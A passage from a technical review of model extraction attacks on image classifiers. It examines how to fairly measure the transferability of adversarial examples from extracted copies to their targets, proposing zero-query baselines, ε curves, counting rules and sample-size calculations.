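Most extraction studies use targets that have had ordinary training. In 2022, Khaled tested whether adversarial training makes a model easier or harder to copy, using Knockoff Nets, which queries the target with unrelated images and trains a substitute on the probabilities the target returns. To copy classifiers of house numbers, Khaled queried ResNet-34 targets with ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and trained VGG-16 substitutes.

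Khaled crafted FGSM or PGD examples from the training images, added them to the training set and retrained the target. This is a weaker defence than the usual form of adversarial training, which keeps crafting new examples as the model learns. For each query budget, the table gives the substitutes' fidelity to the ordinary target and to whichever defended target was easiest to copy at that budget.

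| Queries | Ordinary target | Easiest defended target |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.5% | 65.8% |
| 25,000 | 72.0% | 78.7% |
| 50,000 | 84.8% | 87.4% |

All the targets were 96% to 97% accurate, so differences in accuracy don't explain the gap. But the gap shrinks as the number of queries grows, and picking the best of eight defended targets in each row exaggerates it. With 50,000 queries, two of the eight were either slightly harder to copy than the ordinary target or not meaningfully easier.

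Khaled also found that copies of defended targets resisted adversarial examples better than copies of undefended ones, and concluded that robustness carries over through extraction. But Khaled's explanation implies that the adversarial examples were generated on the targets. If so, the experiment measured transfer from the target to the copy, although Oliynyk and colleagues list the paper among the twelve that report transfer. A copy can resist such examples because it is robust or because its decision boundaries differ from the target's. A white-box attack on the copy would help distinguish these two explanations.

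This affects transfer measured in the usual direction, from copy to target. If a copy learns a defended target's labels but not its robustness, the pair may behave like the two ResNet-50s, with almost no transfer at a small ε despite high fidelity. If the copy also learns the robustness, transfer may be much closer to the white-box rate. Even an exact copy would score only 32.2% against a target like the adversarially trained ResNet-50 if the researcher counts all altered images. Comparing that figure with the rate for a copy of an ordinary model would make the exact copy look like a poor extraction.

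### Raising the rate without a more faithful copy

The substitute's architecture can raise the transfer rate while fidelity falls. Of the five copies that Jindal and colleagues extracted, the one that shared the target's architecture had the highest transfer rate but the second-lowest fidelity.

The effect of pretraining is harder to judge. A substitute that starts from the same public weights as the target may share the target's weaknesses before the attacker sends any queries. The BERT experiments by He and colleagues are consistent with this idea. Adversarial examples transferred better from the copy built on the target's own version of BERT than from the one built on a larger version, but the two copies differed in size as well as starting weights. To isolate pretraining, a researcher would have to keep the architecture and the target's answers fixed and change only the starting weights.

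Indirect evidence from copies suggests that smoothness matters too. Beetham and colleagues' FGSM examples fooled the target more often when they came from one of the copies than when they came from the target itself. Under the linear calculation, this could not happen, because the white-box attack is the strongest possible. It can happen if the target's gradient changes quickly around the image and the copy's does not. Beetham and colleagues suspected this explanation but did not measure the curvature of either model.

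The evidence on SAM, CutMix and adversarial training of the source comes from independently trained models. An attacker could use any of these methods when training a substitute, and the transfer rate would probably change, but it is uncertain whether it would rise or fall. A good copy shares some of the target's peculiarities, so smoothing could remove useful information. Adversarial training looks especially doubtful for copying an ordinary target at a small ε, because defended sources did poorly in the experiments by Fenaux and colleagues.

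Some methods change the transfer rate without retraining the source. Wang, Ge and colleagues report that changing how the gradient passes back through the source's layers consistently improves transfer between models. If only this backward calculation changes, the source still gives every image the same label. Using such a method on a substitute would leave its accuracy and fidelity unchanged, so any increase in the transfer rate would come from how the adversarial examples were crafted and not from the extraction attack.

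## What a fair comparison of extraction attacks requires

In this invented example, one team publishes a transfer rate of 60% for extraction attack A, measured with FGSM at ε = 0.25. Another team publishes 35% for attack B, measured with PGD at ε = 0.03. A reader would probably conclude that A makes better copies. A third team then runs both extraction attacks on the same target and measures each copy's transfer rate in both settings. It also trains a model for the same task without querying the target.

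| Source model | FGSM, ε = 0.25 | PGD, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from attack A | 60% | 22% |
| Copy from attack B | 72% | 35% |
| Model trained without queries | 58% | 12% |

B leads in both settings. Write $T(A,1)$ for A's rate in the FGSM setting and $T(B,2)$ for B's rate in the PGD setting. The gap between the two published figures is then the sum of two differences:

$$\underbrace{T(A,1)-T(B,2)}_{25} = \underbrace{T(A,1)-T(B,1)}_{-12} + \underbrace{T(B,1)-T(B,2)}_{37}$$

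The −12 comes from the extraction methods and the 37 from the change of setting. The two original papers give only the total, so a reader can't work out either part from them.

The last row shows that an attacker who skipped the extraction and used the third model would still fool the target 58% of the time in the FGSM setting. Attack A's queries added 2 percentage points in the FGSM setting and 10 in the PGD setting, while attack B's added 14 and 23.

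### The zero-query baseline

A zero-query baseline is the transfer rate of a model trained with everything the attacker has except the target's answers. Oksuz and colleagues argue for the same kind of baseline in attacks that exploit a model's explanations: the right comparison is the same attacker without the explanations, with all else fixed. For extraction, if $K$ stands for the attacker's data and other knowledge, the equivalent is

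$$\text{gain from queries} = T(K \text{ and the target's answers}) - T(K \text{ alone})$$

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, give a reason to expect a high baseline. They gave an attacker a random subset of the target's training images and trained three kinds of model on them, using the target's probabilities, the target's labels or the correct labels. All three reached nearly the same accuracy, and with 30% of the images they also learned at about the same speed. The target provided little more than image labels, which a paid annotator could have supplied.

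The amount of suitable data made a much larger difference. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the attacker's model reached 79.21% accuracy, and with 50% it reached 92.09%, compared with 95.54% for the target. Extra queries with other kinds of images helped a lot when the attacker had only 1% of the training images, but added at most 1.4% when the attacker had half of them. Shafran and colleagues conclude that access to data like the target's matters more than how the attacker chooses queries. They also point out that published attacks differ in both, which makes it hard to tell why one does better than another.

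They measured accuracy, not transfer, so applying their result to transfer rates is an inference. The gains from returning probabilities instead of labels suggest that the target's answers may well matter more for transfer than for accuracy. In Beetham and colleagues' experiment, the model trained without queries scored far below the best copy under PGD. Researchers therefore have to measure the baseline for each target instead of assuming it is close to the copy's score.

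The right baseline depends on which images the attacker has. An attacker with photographs like the target's training data can train on them with correct labels. If the photographs are unrelated, the attacker can still train a classifier for whatever they show, because an untargeted adversarial example only has to push an image away from the model's current answer. For an attacker with no images, the closest equivalent is a public pretrained model, provided the attacker could download one. Beetham and colleagues trained their baseline on the target's own training data, which their attacker lacked, so comparing against it probably understates what the queries added.

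### A protocol

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend several parts of the protocol below for extraction studies in general. The rest are inferences from published experiments, and nobody has yet tested the whole protocol. The settings are examples for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Part | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One saved ResNet-34 | Oliynyk and colleagues, who also accept a new target of similar accuracy |
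| Attacker | Unrelated photographs, labels only, unknown architecture, 30,000 queries | Oliynyk and colleagues |
| Substitute | Same architecture and starting weights for every attack | Inference |
| Crafting | FGSM, PGD and a momentum technique with gradient averaging | Inference |
| Perturbation | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels out of 255 | Inference, within an agreed upper bound |
| Counting | Every model's label for every image, before and after alteration | Inference |
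| Reference points | Zero-query baseline and white-box attack | Inference |
| Repetition | Five copies per attack, 1,000 images or more | Inference |

A new target of similar accuracy is good enough for many comparisons of accuracy and fidelity. It is riskier for transfer, because two equally accurate targets may differ in how easily small alterations to an input fool them. Attacking the same saved weights each time removes this problem. Giving the substitutes the same architecture and starting weights removes two other differences that can change the transfer rate even when the attacker queries the target in the same way. If a method needs a particular architecture, the researcher can test it with that one as well as the shared one.

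Oliynyk and colleagues also ask researchers to state whether any model was pretrained, to check whether the attacker's images overlap with the target's, and to leave the standard test set intact. If the attacker uses the target to label images for tuning the substitute, those queries should count towards the budget. They recommend reporting both accuracy and fidelity, and testing each new component of an attack separately.

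Rerunning a rival attack as published may still be unfair to it. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 attacks that craft adversarial examples without access to the target's internals. Some papers had compared a new attack with older ones designed for an attacker who knew less. In one such case, Suya and colleagues improved the older attack by letting it use substitute models, and the newer attack's claimed advantage disappeared. Likewise, if some extraction methods in a comparison receive probabilities, a method designed for labels should be adapted to use them too.

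### Several techniques and a curve over ε

Of the three crafting techniques in the table, PGD tests similarity, while the momentum technique is closer to what a capable attacker would use. FGSM is mainly for comparing new results with older ones. The researcher should publish the code, number of steps, step size and number of restarts for each technique, because programs with the same name can behave very differently.

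Some techniques compute many gradients per step, so techniques that run for the same number of steps can use different amounts of computation. Suya and colleagues argue for giving each technique the same running time instead. In their tests, this let some techniques run for more steps and succeed more often.

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues call for an agreed upper bound on acceptable perturbation. This would stop researchers from raising scores with ever larger perturbations. It wouldn't be enough to make scores comparable, since under a bound of 8/255 one team could use 3/255 and another 8/255.

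Results from Zhao, Chen and colleagues show what testing at a single value of ε can miss. They pretrained substitute models on unlabelled images in one of four ways, then used 2,000 queries to copy classifiers. SimCLR trains a network to recognise two altered versions of the same image as a pair, while BAE learns by reconstructing images. The table gives FGSM transfer rates.

| ε | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | CIFAR-10, BAE | Gap | STL-10, SimCLR | STL-10, BAE | Gap |
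|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 42.69% | 18.44% | 24.3 | 12.39% | 7.77% | 4.6 |
| 0.06 | 82.70% | 58.61% | 24.1 | 32.02% | 19.98% | 12.0 |
| 0.09 | 88.35% | 79.40% | 9.0 | 53.01% | 40.59% | 12.4 |
| 0.12 | 89.32% | 86.37% | 3.0 | 67.26% | 60.51% | 6.8 |
| 0.15 | 89.66% | 88.71% | 1.0 | 75.16% | 73.78% | 1.4 |

The gap is widest at ε = 0.03 and 0.06 on CIFAR-10, and at 0.06 and 0.09 on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. In the STL-10 experiment, the attacker's images also differed from the target's training set. No single ε in this range would have been best for both datasets. At 0.15, the pretraining methods look almost equally good on either dataset.

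The CIFAR-10 rates also level off just below 90%. With ten equally common classes, a target that answered at random would be wrong 90% of the time. The larger alterations may therefore be destroying most of the information in the pictures. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn about this problem in untargeted tests at 16/255. A test at ε = 0 and a random-noise control at each size would help check for it. Researchers should publish the whole curve, because anyone who picks one ε after seeing the results can pick the one that favours their own attack.

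### Counting rule, baseline and ceiling

Even when a researcher states the counting rule behind a transfer rate, readers can't calculate the rate under other rules. Publishing five labels for each image takes almost no effort: the correct label, and the labels that the copy and the target each assign before and after the alteration. Readers could then compute any of the usual rates, with or without the examples that failed on the copy and the images that the target already got wrong.

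When the rate includes examples that failed on the copy, even an exact copy scores no more than the white-box attack on the target. That white-box rate is a natural ceiling. With $T_0$ for the zero-query baseline and $T_w$ for the white-box rate, a copy with transfer rate $T$ has covered this share of the distance between them:

$$\frac{T-T_0}{T_w-T_0}$$

Beetham and colleagues' PGD results include both the baseline, 55.01%, and the ceiling, 96.78%. Their four label-only copies had transfer rates from 54.71% to 73.08%. On the new scale, those rates become −1% to 43%, and the best copy trained on probabilities reaches 86%. The scale fails for their FGSM results because examples crafted on one copy fooled the target more often than examples crafted on the target itself. It is also unstable when the baseline and ceiling are close together, so it should appear alongside the plain rates, not replace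 them.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath et al., 2026) plots how often adversarial examples made on extracted copies of the target, a small CIFAR-10 classifier, fool the target itself. Its reference points are a CIFAR-10 model trained without access to the target and a white-box attack. The attacks used 75 steps of PGD at ε = 5/255. Examples from the independent model fooled the target less often than the white-box attack did. Examples from the copies worked better as the attacker gathered more information, overtaking those from the independent model and eventually doing about as well as the white-box attack. The copies came from simulated, noise-free measurements of a chip's power use, not from queries, so the result doesn't show which query method is best. An ordinary extraction study could use the same plot with the number of queries on the horizontal axis.

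### How many images and training runs

If $n$ test images give a transfer rate of $p$, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a rate of 50%, the margin of error is 4.4 points either way with 500 images and 2.2 points with 2,000. In the invented example, 500 images would not be enough to show that attack A's 60% was really higher than the baseline's 58%.

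Testing every copy on the same images makes comparisons more precise. Suppose that, of 500 images, 100 fool the target only when crafted on B's copy and 40 only when crafted on A's. The difference is 60 images, or 12 points. If $c$ and $b$ are those two counts, its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(c-b)^2/n}}{n}$$

which gives an interval of 4.5 points either way. Two separate sets of 500 images would give 5.8.

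The same attack can produce a better or worse copy depending on the random starting weights and the order of queries, and testing on more images doesn't reduce this variation. If five copies had transfer rates with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval for their average would extend about 3.7 points either way.

Some attacks also fail outright on some runs. In *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested five methods that generate artificial images, running each method ten times on each of two targets. Without real images to guide the generator, each method collapsed in one to four of the ten runs on each target. Averaging only the successful runs would make such a method look more dependable than it is, so a fair comparison needs to include the number of failures.

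### The closest published experiments

No published study appears to test several extraction methods on one target with several crafting techniques, each at several values of ε. Zhao, Chen and colleagues varied the extraction method and ε but used only FGSM. Beetham and colleagues compared four extraction methods under FGSM and PGD at one ε.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues covered more methods, using nine to copy a classifier of 200 bird species. They crafted untargeted adversarial examples with three techniques at ε = 10/255. Their own method, SPSG, slightly changes one region of a photograph at a time and queries the target with each version to find which regions affect the answer. The table shows results for four of the nine methods when the target returned its top label with a confidence score.

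| Extraction method | FGSM | Basic iterative | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPSG | 25.47% | 29.03% | 29.31% |
| Dual Student | 25.21% | 28.77% | 23.51% |
| InverseNet | 24.86% | 26.76% | 27.22% |
| ActiveThief | 24.34% | 26.77% | 27.52% |

SPSG ranks first under every crafting technique, but Dual Student drops from second of nine under the first two to seventh under PGD. Taken at face value, this shows that the crafting technique can change the ranking of extraction methods.

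There are several reasons to doubt it. The basic iterative method and PGD differ mainly in their starting point, which had little effect in Li and colleagues' tests, so a five-point drop for one copy is hard to explain. Seven of the nine FGSM rates are within 1.3 points of each other, and the transfer rates have no error margins. Some of the paper's numbers also look like copying errors, because three rows of fidelity and accuracy scores for the bird classifier are identical to the rows for three other methods on a different dataset. The methods had equal numbers of real photographs but very different numbers of queries, from 10,000 to about 1.3 million in one set of bird experiments.

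Recent work on language models suggests that controlled comparisons are practical. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives six extraction attacks the same query budget, trains a fresh substitute for each and scores all of them under the same conditions. Four of the attacks use a shared pool of queries, and the other two generate their own. The benchmark measures capability, fidelity and output quality, and would need an added transfer test to compare the attacks on adversarial transferability.

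For image classifiers, most of the computation would go into training. Running four extraction methods and a baseline five times each produces 25 models. Applying three techniques at five non-zero values of ε to 1,000 images for each model then produces 375,000 adversarial examples. That is less than 2% of the 20 million queries that Beetham and colleagues allowed for extracting a single copy.

### Objections to a fixed protocol

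A fixed set of techniques will go out of date, and researchers may start to design extraction methods that do well on those specific techniques. Publishing the weights of the target and all the copies would help, because anyone could then score the old copies with a new technique. This works best with targets the researchers trained themselves, since publishing a copy of a company's model would raise legal and ethical problems. The set of techniques could also have version numbers, with PGD kept in every version so that results can be compared across versions.

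A more serious objection is that one protocol can't serve both purposes of measuring transfer. Estimating the threat requires the strongest attack, while testing similarity requires fixed settings, even if they are weak. A short list of standard techniques could understate the threat, much as benchmarks limited to undefended source models did in the study by Fenaux and colleagues.

A researcher can use the same copies to measure both similarity and threat by reporting two scores. The similarity score would use PGD over the whole curve, and the threat score would use the best technique for each copy at the largest acceptable ε. The researcher should choose that technique on separate images, since picking the best of many results on the final test set would inflate the score. The baseline is also useful for the threat score. In the invented example, completely preventing attack A would reduce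 the attacker's success in the FGSM setting only from 60% to 58%.

Others may object that transfer measures similarity indirectly, and that fidelity on inputs near the decision boundary would measure it better. Jagielski and colleagues came close to this by measuring fidelity on FGSM examples crafted on the target. This tests every copy on the same images, unlike crafting the examples on each copy.

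It is even possible to avoid crafting techniques. The researcher takes two test images with different labels, $x$ and $x'$, and repeatedly halves the line between them to find a point $z$ where the target's answer changes. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length. With $u$ for the direction of the line and $d$ for a small distance, the test is whether the copy agrees with the target on both sides:

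$$\hat f(z-du)=f(z-du)\quad\text{and}\quad \hat f(z+du)=f(z+du)$$

An exact copy passes at every $d$, and a smaller $d$ makes the test stricter. The test requires no gradients, so it would work on a hosted model that returns only labels.

This test also has weaknesses. A point halfway between two photographs looks like a double exposure, and a copy might agree with the target there but not in the directions that adversarial examples take. The researcher also still has to choose $d$, much as with ε. If experiments confirm that the test separates good copies from bad ones, it seems the better choice for comparing how closely two copies follow the target's boundaries. It doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed, so a threat estimate still requires adversarial examples crafted on the copy.
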